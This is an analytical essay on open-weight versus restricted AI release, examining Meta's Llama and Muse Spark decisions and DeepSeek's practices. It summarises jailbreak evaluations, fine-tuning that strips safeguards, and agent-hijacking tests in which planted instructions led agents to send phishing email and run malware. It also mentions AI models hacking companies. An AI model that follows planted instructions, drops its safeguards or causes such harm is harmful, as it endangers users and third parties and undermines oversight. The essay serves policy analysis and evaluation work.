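# Open release and restricted access: two rival ideas of safety among AI developers

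## Model weights, release decisions and the two ideas of safety

Every company that develops a large AI model has to decide who may use it and in what form. Some publish the model as files that anyone can download. Others keep the files on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. Both groups say their choice makes AI safer. In practice, they disagree about what to do with one component of the model, its weights.

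A language model is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training adjusts over many examples to improve the outputs. After training, they hold what the model has learned. To run the model, a user also needs its architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and inference code, which carries out the plan.

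Training a model is expensive, but anyone who obtains its weights pays only for the download and the hardware to run it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta published in 2023, would cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours on a specialised chip at $1.80 an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

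### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own computers keeps a good deal of control after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists the main powers as monitoring how people use the model, updating the filters, revoking access and shutting the system down.

If a customer of a hosted model spends a week trying to get instructions for a nerve agent from it, the developer can notice the pattern, ban the account and add a filter that protects the model for every user by the next morning. If the same person has downloaded the weights, he runs the model on his own machine, where the developer cannot see his requests and has no account to ban. He can also keep using the old version after the developer publishes a better-guarded one.

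Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. Some safeguards are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, and further training (fine-tuning) can remove them. Others are filters in the surrounding code, which the user can delete. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites research in which well-meaning users did this while fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the change. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues note that similar problems arise there, although the developer decides which methods to allow.

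A little control remains after a developer publishes a model's weights. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post open models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual wrongdoers but not motivated ones, who can find another copy. Companies that rent out computers for running open models know which models their customers use, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Licence terms give even less control. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

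### From internal use to published weights

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. The table lists the main forms of access and what the developer still controls under each.

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything |
| Hosted service, vetted customers | Use the model after the developer approves them | Monitor, filter, update, ban, shut down, and choose each customer |
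| Hosted service, open to the public | Use the model in an application or build it into other software, sometimes with limited fine-tuning | Monitor, filter, update, ban, shut down |
| Vetted download | Hold, run and change a copy after approval | Turn away new applicants, and rely on the approved ones not to share |
| Published weights | Download, run, change and pass on the model | Publish a new version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one |
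| Published weights, training data and code | All of that, and also inspect and repeat the training | The same as for published weights |

Restricted access covers the hosted rows of the table, where the developer keeps the weights and controls who may use the model and for what. A staged release moves down the table, or to larger groups within one row, with a decision before each step. A vetted download is an unstable compromise, since a single approved user can pass the files to everybody else. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, from March 2023, as evidence that limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce.

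Most downloadable models are not open source, though many people call them that. Open-source software comes with human-readable code that users may study, change and share. Model weights are not human-readable in that way. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires developers to supply the weights, the code that produced them and information about the training data. Few well-known models qualify. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licences and without training code. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes open-weight release as "open distribution" rather than an open model.

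The distinction matters for safety because inspection is one of the main benefits that advocates of openness promise. With the weights alone, an outsider can probe a model, examine its internals and try to break it, but cannot rebuild it from scratch, check whether the questions in a published test were in the training data, or trace a bias to its source.

### A decision that runs one way

A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them once they are public. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to wait, in addition to any risks it can already identify, because waiting keeps both options available.

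Waiting also keeps the weights from researchers who need them and from users who cannot pay for a hosted service or cannot send it their data (hospitals, for example). It becomes less useful if somebody else publishes a comparable model. That may not take long, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

The safety of keeping weights private depends on how well they are secured. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) lists hacking, leaks, reverse engineering and copying of the model's behaviour as ways a closed developer can lose control. Some customers, including governments, also run closed models on their own premises, where the developer may be unable to cut them off. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting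 that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would get the strongest models and could remove their safeguards, unconstrained by reputation or a licence.

### Many eyes or one gatekeeper

The strongest case for open weights is that nobody should have to depend on one company's competence or good faith. A closed developer decides alone what its model may do, what counts as misuse and which of its faults the public hears about. Once the weights are public, thousands of people with different interests can look for faults. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outside scrutiny of earlier digital technology, including by the groups most exposed to harm, found problems that developers had missed. Defenders can also adapt an open model to protect their own systems while keeping their data in-house. Having a variety of models helps too, because if most of the world's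 software depends on two or three, one flaw reaches everyone at once. Access to a closed model may also be withdrawn by someone other than the developer who built its safeguards. In 2026, as Stanford HAI recounts, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a closed developer, to take two of its models offline, and the customers who relied on them had no say.

The strongest argument for restricted access rests on how little anyone knows about a model when it is released. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If he is right, some dangerous abilities will come to light only after release. A developer that restricts access and monitors use can then correct the mistake for every user, which is impossible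 once the weights are published. On this view, safety consists mostly of monitoring and withdrawal, because they still work when the pre-release tests were wrong.

Open release makes scrutiny possible, but nobody is obliged to do it, and attackers may move faster than defenders. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to cover every opening, and that experts in early polling leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. A closed developer can see every request but may not know which ones to block, because a request to find the flaws in a piece of software reads much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker.

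Each developer's commercial interests favor the same release policy as its principles, so it is hard to tell whether those principles are sincere. A closed developer sells access to its models, and its users' conversations help it improve the next one. A developer that publishes weights can gain wide adoption and free improvements from outsiders, and can undercut rivals that depend on charging for access.

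I think the disagreement is partly empirical, and the safer approach may depend on the danger. Many defenders with good tools may well do better than a gatekeeper when harm is frequent, modest and repairable, but the ability to withdraw a model matters much more when a single successful attack could kill thousands of people.

### Marginal risk

Both camps judge whether a model is too dangerous to publish by its marginal risk, meaning the risk that its release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea into a framework for open models. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then assesses how much risk the open model adds, how easily new defences could counter it, and which assumptions the assessment depends on. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete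 in six. They initially estimated that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but considerable risk in the making of sexual images of real people without their consent. They made the software estimate in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anthropic has since withheld a model from the public because of its cyber capabilities.

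In an invented example, criminals would commit 100 successful frauds a year if AI models did not exist, and they commit 110 with the models already in circulation. A developer wants to publish the weights of a new model and expects the figure to rise to 113. The marginal risk is 3 frauds a year compared with the models already available, or 13 compared with a world without AI models. If the developer publishes any model that adds no more than 5, it would publish under the first baseline and hold back under the second, even though its forecast is the same.

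Percentage increases can mislead here because they leave out the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, three extra frauds on top of 110 are a minor problem, but the same proportional rise in a crime with 110,000 victims a year would add 3,000 victims.

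The case for measuring this way is that the alternatives are worse. Nobody can reliably estimate the total risk of a rare catastrophe, and a developer that ignored the baseline would have to withhold a model because it repeats information already on Wikipedia. The main objection, raised by Bengio and colleagues, is that successive releases can greatly increase total risk even when each one looks acceptable on its own. In the example, 113 becomes the baseline for the next developer, who also adds 3. After ten such releases, criminals commit 140 frauds a year even though every developer has kept to the rule.

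Publishing weights makes the rise in risk hard to reverse, because developers could still improve the safeguards on ten hosted models but not on ten that people can download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the practice of judging each open-weight release against the developer's previous one, calling it a slippery slope. Real increases will not add up as neatly as in the example, because improved defences lower the total, while two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

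The effect also reaches closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) examined the published safety frameworks of thirteen AI developers and found that at least six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, allowed for comparison with competitors' models. A company could therefore relax its own safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. The paper notes that an aviation company would have trouble persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

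As a remedy, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests reserving the heaviest testing for open releases that go beyond the best closed models. Neither proposal settles who is responsible for the 140 in the example, where each developer answers for 3.

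### Safety culture

Rules of this kind leave room for judgement, so much depends on how an organisation behaves when a safe decision is expensive. The nuclear industry calls this "safety culture", a term introduced by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in its report on the review that followed the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. The term came into wide use before people agreed on its meaning, and the group later defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its people, which ensures that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". The group wanted plant operators to say openly that safety would, if necessary, override production and schedules.

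Attitudes are hard to see from outside, and the group expected everyone in the industry to claim they already had the right ones ("But this is what we do already"). It therefore looked for tangible signs, such as whether a company gives its safety staff enough money and time, or whether its internal reviewers report to senior management. It also warned that good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically.

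The analogy between nuclear power and AI is imperfect. A nuclear operator answers to a regulator with legal powers, while most AI safety commitments are voluntary. The operator also keeps control of its reactor after startup, but a developer that publishes model weights cannot take them back. That developer has to show its safety culture almost entirely before release, whereas a closed developer shows it every day afterwards, by whether its staff read alerts and act on them.

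The IAEA's approach of judging attitudes by their visible results does carry over, and it suggests three questions to ask of any release decision: what the developer feared, what it trusted to prevent that, and what happened when that trust was tested. The developer may have feared a bioweapon, a leak or a competitor, and the fear it announces is not always the one behind its decision. It may have trusted its own tests, a licence or the vigilance of strangers. The test of that trust might be a theft, an outside evaluation, or a rival's release that put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Some safeguards have never been seriously tested, and Özcan and colleagues caution against reading the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

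## Meta: from Llama to the closed Muse Spark and back to open weights

Meta has tried both open release and restricted access. It published the weights of its Llama models for about three years, kept the weights of its next model private in April 2026, and published the weights of a later version of that model six months afterwards. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote public essays about the policy during this period, so readers can compare his stated reasons with the company's decisions.

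### The case for Llama

Meta launched Llama in February 2023. After its attempt to limit downloads failed, it published later generations more freely. In July 2024 Zuckerberg released a new generation with an essay defending open release on principle. Meta claimed that the largest of the new models was the first open model to match the best closed ones, so he was now defending the open release of top-tier systems.

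Time reported that Zuckerberg treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He argued that open models would cause fewer accidents because outsiders could examine and improve them, as they do with open-source software. He thought governments and large companies could use their own AI to keep deliberate misusers in check because they have far more computing power than a criminal gang, provided that everyone had models of a similar generation. He also argued that secrecy would not keep models from China, because most technology companies fall far short of the security needed to stop Chinese spies from stealing weights. In his view, closed models would mainly shut out startups, universities and small businesses.

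Zuckerberg acknowledged Meta's commercial interest in open release. Apple controls what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its sales there, and he did not want to depend on another company's platform again. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes him as saying that releasing Llama "doesn’t undercut our revenue", because Meta does not make its money by selling access to models. He suggested that closed developers might be warning about open models because they do make their money that way. The same suspicion of self-interest applies to him, since bills then under discussion in California and Washington would have limited what Meta could publish.

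He also allowed for exceptions. According to Nolan, he said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish a model. He went further in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", his name for AI that surpasses human abilities and works for individuals. He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". The AI newsletter Transformer agreed with him on that point, though it found little else to like in the letter.

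### Muse Spark, closed and then open

On 8 April 2026 Meta announced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception among users and in independent rankings. Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would also include open models.

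By August Meta was selling an improved version, Muse Spark 1.2, and charging by the token, a short piece of text. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports that customers could not download the model, and that those who let Meta train future models on their requests paid less than a tenth of the standard price. Meta now had the kind of revenue that, by Zuckerberg's 2024 reasoning, gave closed developers a motive to oppose openness.

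On 10 August he published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop. Hugging Face (2026) lists the model as having 30 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard licence that allows commercial use. Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks.

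It did so on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. The model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the model promised in August, although Meta gave the open version extra safety training. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

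Meta has not returned to its Llama policy of 2024, however, when it published its best model. In 2026 it publishes a model that is a step behind its best and sells access to the newest. Three days before the October release, it announced two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full. It claims that they rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

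### Does wide scrutiny make open models safer?

Zuckerberg's first argument for open release, that scrutiny reduces accidental harm, has four premises:

1. Every large model has faults that its developer did not intend and has not noticed.
2. Publishing the weights lets far more people look for those faults than the developer could employ.
3. Some of those people will find faults and report them.
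4. Somebody will then repair the faults, and the repairs will reach the people who use the model.

If all four hold, an open model should do less unintended harm than a similar closed one. In open-source software they often hold. Suppose a programmer finds that a hospital's booking program mixes up patients who share a surname. She can read the source code, find the line that compares only surnames, and correct it. Anyone can check her correction by reading it, and every hospital that installs the next update gets the fix.

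A language model might sometimes recommend a dangerous dose of a drug when the user mentions a certain second medicine. No line in the weights would show this fault. Reading the 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open at one per second would take about 26,000 years and would not reveal it. Outsiders can find the fault only by asking the model many questions or by using specialised methods that trace which internal patterns produce an answer. Those methods are still immature, and most people who download a model do not know how to use them.

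Outsiders can do much of the questioning with a closed model too, because anyone can send a hosted model requests about medicines. With the weights, however, they can test in private, without the developer's filters or the risk of a ban, on a copy that does not change from month to month. They can also retrain the model to learn how easily its refusals can be removed. Publishing the weights therefore widens scrutiny, but by less than the comparison with software suggests.

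The comparison is weakest on repair. Correcting the dosage fault requires further training, which may change the model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The developer can then publish a new version, but each user has to choose to download it, and anyone who adapted the old version has to adapt the new one from scratch. Customers of a hosted model get the correction without doing anything.

Meta may now get some of both advantages. It hosts Muse Spark 1.2 and has published a close relative of it, so a fault that an outsider finds in the open model may also exist in the hosted one, where Meta can fix it quickly. An attacker could also use the open model to test attacks in private before trying them on Meta's service.

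The scrutiny argument therefore gives good reason to think that open weights help people find faults, but much weaker reason to think that users end up safer. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, as Zuckerberg recognised when he addressed that separately.

### Is concentrated control itself the danger?

By August 2026 the other argument had become his main one. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

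1. Very capable AI will give whoever controls it great power over everyone else.
2. If developers respond to the dangers of AI by restricting the strongest models, a few companies and governments will hold that power.
3. Nobody can count on them to use it well, however good their intentions are today.
4. When many people and institutions have comparable models, they can resist and correct one another.

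By this reasoning, spreading AI widely is a safety measure, and restricting it creates the most serious danger. In an interview reported in Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, Zuckerberg told Mike Allen that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

The argument for open weights does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The customers who lost access to two Anthropic models under a US export-control order in 2026 had depended on one company, and that company had to obey one government. Both sides worry about mistakes that nobody could undo. Published weights cannot be taken back, but it may be just as hard to take power back from an organisation with a large lead in AI, so the permanence of release is not enough to rebut the argument.

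Critics have mostly attacked the fourth premise. In 2024 Andrea Miotti, who directs the safety group Control AI, used disease as an example of the attacker's advantage, telling Time that a virus can kill in days while a treatment may take years to reach people. In that kind of contest, attackers and defenders with comparable tools do not have equal chances. Wider distribution can also raise the number of attempted attacks, which makes a success more likely even if the defences stay equally good. If each attempt at a mass attack has a 5 percent chance of getting past the defences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23 percent with five independent attempts and 92 percent with fifty. Other people's AI would also do little to deter an attacker who is willing to die.

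Zuckerberg replies that distribution improves defences too. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports that his August essay proposed giving the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and patch security flaws. His argument is plausible for software, where a defender can install a patch within days, though many organisations are slow to do so. It is much harder to see what the equivalent of a patch would be for a new disease.

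Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected in 2024 that the large actors in Zuckerberg's scheme are not all benevolent. He argued that authoritarian states could use open models against their own people, and that countries with weak institutions would face AI-assisted attacks without the resources to police them. His objection points to a tension between Zuckerberg's two essays. In 2024 Zuckerberg relied on big institutions having more computing power than the people they police, but in 2026 he warned that AI built for companies and governments would shift power from individuals to large institutions. He could reconcile the two if there were many large institutions and none dominated. Publishing weights does little to bring that about, because it gives everyone the same models but leaves computing power as unequal as before.

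Miotti remarked that Zuckerberg concedes hostile states can steal model weights and then proposes to give them away. That is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg argued that secrecy disadvantages everyone else and keeps out only the weaker rivals. But the risk of theft is just as good a reason to spend more on security. A thief also has to steal each new generation and presumably will not share it with everyone, while a published model reaches criminals who could never have broken into a data centre.

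Even if spreading AI is a safety measure, that alone doesn't justify publishing weights. Most of the access that Zuckerberg promises in the August essay would come through Meta: a personal agent for everyone, free versions for billions of people, and an auction to set the price of extra computing. OpenAI could say much the same about ChatGPT. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, made this objection on the day the essay appeared. He argued that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system, because if everybody's agent runs on Meta's computers, Meta can change all of them.

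Publishing weights does meet Goertzel's objection, at least for people who can afford the hardware, because Meta cannot alter or withdraw a copy that someone runs at home. The concentration argument therefore most strongly supports publishing weights, which Meta plans to do for its older models but not its newest.

In the essay, Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode for personal agents, in which even Meta could not see what people ask. This would make hosted models less different from open ones. Meta could still update such a service or shut it down, but it would lose most of its ability to notice misuse.

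Other critics say Zuckerberg is addressing the wrong problem. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that he turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether people can control the systems. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked how Meta expected to control something far more capable (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). If nobody can reliably control a model, spreading copies of it does not help and may make a failure harder to contain. Zuckerberg does write that humanity must keep control of superintelligence, so he and his critics differ mainly over how likely concentrated power and loss of control are.

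They also differ over remedies. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a critical reply to the essay, denies that the only choice is between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. It lists independent audits, legal liability for harm, rules for high-risk uses and public funding of research as other ways to limit a powerful company. None of these requires publishing dangerous weights. Most of them depend on governments, though, which is a drawback for Zuckerberg because he counts governments among the institutions that might hold too much power.

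### Meta's own rules for release

Meta has a written policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to deploy. On the day it announced Muse Spark in April 2026, it replaced the earlier version with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. In October it said it had tested Muse Spark Open under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so it may have revised or renamed the April policy.

The April framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. Oddly, the third gets much less weight in Zuckerberg's essay. For each area, Meta names catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could lead to them, and identifies the abilities a model would need to contribute. Staff then test the model, usually before adding safeguards, and rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower, depending on how much it would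 help someone carry out a scenario.

Meta says that it would develop or deploy a model that would contribute substantially to one of these scenarios "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". This condition leaves open how long Meta would hold a model back. It ought to be much harder to meet for an open release, because most safeguards can be removed or no longer apply once people can download the weights. Meta distinguishes between open and closed release when it plans its tests, and it says the tests take account of how others might enhance a model. If Meta applied the framework strictly, it could be allowed to sell access to a dangerous model but not to publish the weights.

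Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release. In its announcement, Meta stresses the model's additional safety training but also recommends a tool for training the model further, which a user could probably use to undo the safety training. A worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as it can before release, would give better evidence of whether the model is safe to release. Meta does not describe such a test in the announcement. It refers readers to a document published with the model for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

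The delay matters more for open weights than it would for a hosted model. In the April framework, Meta promised to update its published risk report promptly when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. If outside experts find a serious gap in the report on Muse Spark Open, it will be too late for Meta to withhold the weights.

The April framework also gives one executive a great deal of authority. Meta's Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation process and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and either of them can approve a model for deployment. A team of reviewers examines the remaining risk first, and staff can report breaches anonymously, but the final decision rests with someone who is also responsible for the success of Meta's AI. Meta can change these rules, and it has refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose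 AI.

In August Zuckerberg offered a partial remedy. Axios reported that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and to review whether releases meet them. He argued that such decisions should not rest with him alone, though he still controls the company, as Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) points out. The power to approve criteria could matter a lot if the board insisted on, for example, worst-case fine-tuning tests for every open model. Reviewing compliance matters less if it happens after a model is published. Neither power clearly lets the board veto a particular release, and Meta's October announcement does not mention the board.

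### A safety value or a commercial choice?

If Meta closed Muse Spark in April because it feared dangerous capabilities, its decision to publish a later, more capable version in October needs explaining. Meta may have learned more from testing, the extra safety training may have reassured it, or strong open models from Chinese developers may have reduced the marginal risk of adding one more. Meta has publicly cited only the safety training and the test results, and that training is the easiest of its safeguards to remove.

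The commercial explanation fits the dates better. Meta closed its models when Llama had fallen behind and the company was starting to sell access to a stronger successor. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum and reassure investors, and that the move gave it a political argument for government support against Chinese rivals. In his essay, Zuckerberg also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Companies trying to catch up have more reason to want this than the leaders do. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open-source AI matters, but warned that Meta alone would benefit if everybody used Meta's systems.

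Meta now gives away its small model on generous terms, publishes the large one under a more restrictive licence, and keeps the newest closed. This order could reflect concern about dangerous capabilities or a wish to protect revenue. The licence's commercial limits are stronger evidence of motive, and they suggest the second, because they protect Meta's income but do nothing to stop criminals, who would ignore them. The extra safety training suggests concern about danger, but only weakly, since it also protects Meta's reputation.

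Zuckerberg's argument that a few companies should not control AI is probably more than a cover story. He has made some version of it since 2024, through both changes of policy, and it seems to have grown out of Meta's experience of depending on Apple. He can sincerely believe it and also prefer the remedies that help Meta. But the belief has not determined what Meta does with its weights. If concentrated control were the overriding danger, Meta would most need to publish its newest and most powerful models, and it is keeping those closed.

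## DeepSeek and Mistral: open weights as research culture and as independence

Meta argues that open weights make AI safer. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China, and Mistral, in Paris, also publish some of the strongest open-weight models, but neither relies much on that argument. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, treats publishing as a normal part of good research. Mistral's leaders want customers to own a model that no foreign company or government can take away. Both reasons could be good ones, but neither shows what the company thinks a criminal might do with its models.

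### DeepSeek: publishing as a habit of research

Liang made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and used it to start DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an English translation of a long interview he gave in July 2024. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect its lead if it gave its inventions away. Liang answered that secrecy protects a lead only briefly in such a fast-moving field, and that the company's lasting advantage is a team that knows how to invent things. He said the team loses nothing by publishing, and that publishing earns it respect and pleases researchers, who like to see others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

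He also had a national reason. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years applying other people's inventions and should start contributing their own. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved away from openness, he said DeepSeek would not.

He went further at a meeting with investors in May 2026, when DeepSeek was raising 50 billion yuan, two-fifths of it from Liang himself. A transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* that institutions that invested in DeepSeek confirmed it was genuine, though DeepSeek did not answer questions. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* cautions that Liang has not confirmed the recording.

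Liang explained to the investors how a company can earn money from a model that anyone may run. He said DeepSeek sets its prices so that its equipment pays for itself in ten months, which he described as a sixfold profit. (Equipment that earns back its price every ten months earns it six times over in five years.) Other firms can download the same model and sell access to it, but he claimed that their costs are higher, so they make no profit at DeepSeek's price. If DeepSeek wanted a hundredfold profit, a rival content with twentyfold could undercut it.

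Liang also said that DeepSeek could charge up to twice as much without losing much business. So openness costs DeepSeek nothing only because Liang has chosen to charge less than he could. A company with more demanding shareholders could not simply copy the policy, and DeepSeek may face the same pressure from shareholders if it lists on a stock exchange.

According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang also said that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself, which is roughly what Meta does now. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports only that the best models will probably stay open. Liang predicted that history would cast aside anyone who tried to keep the gains from AI to themselves. This resembles Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated control, but Liang was talking about who gets the profits and did not present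 openness as a safeguard.

### A plan for self-improving models

Liang expects AI to advance in steps. This year's step is agents, which carry out tasks on their own. After that he wants continual learning, in which models keep learning from their work instead of starting each task afresh. He thinks such a model could develop its own successor. He told the investors that the first purpose of each new DeepSeek model is to help DeepSeek build the next one.

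Liang presented the ability to speed up AI research as the goal, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI treat it as a possible reason for stronger safeguards. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost anything a person can, never came up in the four-hour conversation. The thirteen investor questions that The Low Down translated cover matters such as data, research priorities and revenue, but not misuse.

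I would not read much into Liang's silence, because he was asking for money and people seldom raise dangers that their audience has not mentioned. The investors' silence means a bit more, because it suggests that they were not pressing him on what he would do with a model too dangerous to publish. His two plans also fit together awkwardly. If he builds a model that can improve itself and keeps nothing stronger in-house than what he releases, everybody gets that model, including people he would never have chosen to give it to.

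### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek has written more about safety than Liang's interviews suggest. In January 2025 it published the weights of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. In September *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo and colleagues, 2025), which included a statement on ethics and safety. The researchers warned that attackers could use jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, to obtain plans for making explosives, and that R1's better reasoning would make such plans more workable. They also warned that anyone could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

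DeepSeek's researchers tested how often the model gave harmful answers, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks. They rated the safety of the model on its own as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated it much safer with the "risk control system", a set of filters that DeepSeek runs around its hosted service, and advised others who build services on open models to install something similar.

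Under that advice, DeepSeek and every other business filter requests from their own users, but nobody filters the requests of someone who runs R1 at home. The paper also came out eight months after the weights, so its warnings could not affect the decision to release them.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* complains that OpenAI delayed an open model for extra safety testing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba followed with comparable models and "presented no equivalent evaluations". The complaint is too harsh if it means DeepSeek has published no safety tests. But refusal tests are not equivalent to a worst-case fine-tuning test, because they show only how a model behaves as released.

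DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it discloses. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing an unnamed source, reported that the company had tested its models for dangerous abilities, including self-replication and cyberattack, but had not published the results.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

Soon after R1 appeared, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it with an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a standard test collection. R1 complied with all 50, GPT-4o with 86 percent and OpenAI's o1-preview with 26 percent. Fifty is a small sample, but if R1 refused more than about 6 percent of such requests, it would have been unlikely to comply with all 50. The result is broadly in line with DeepSeek's own undemanding comparison of R1 with GPT-4o.

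In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a larger evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May 2025 and V3.1) with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on the American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

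CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary used the report to proclaim American dominance in AI, so some suspicion is reasonable. Cisco has an interest as well, since it sells security products. Still, CAISI and Cisco used different methods and reached the same conclusion about jailbreaks.

Neither result shows how much harm a capable user could do with DeepSeek's models. A model that readily answers a question about nerve agents may answer it badly. Refusals are also a weaker safeguard in a downloaded model. The Centre for Future Generations says thousands of models with their safety measures deliberately removed are available on Hugging Face.

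The hijacking result seems to me more worrying for ordinary users. A small company that downloads R1 to handle its email wants the model to resist planted instructions and has no reason to remove the model's protections. If those protections are weak, the company has to notice the problem and build its own defences.

### Mistral: a model nobody can switch off

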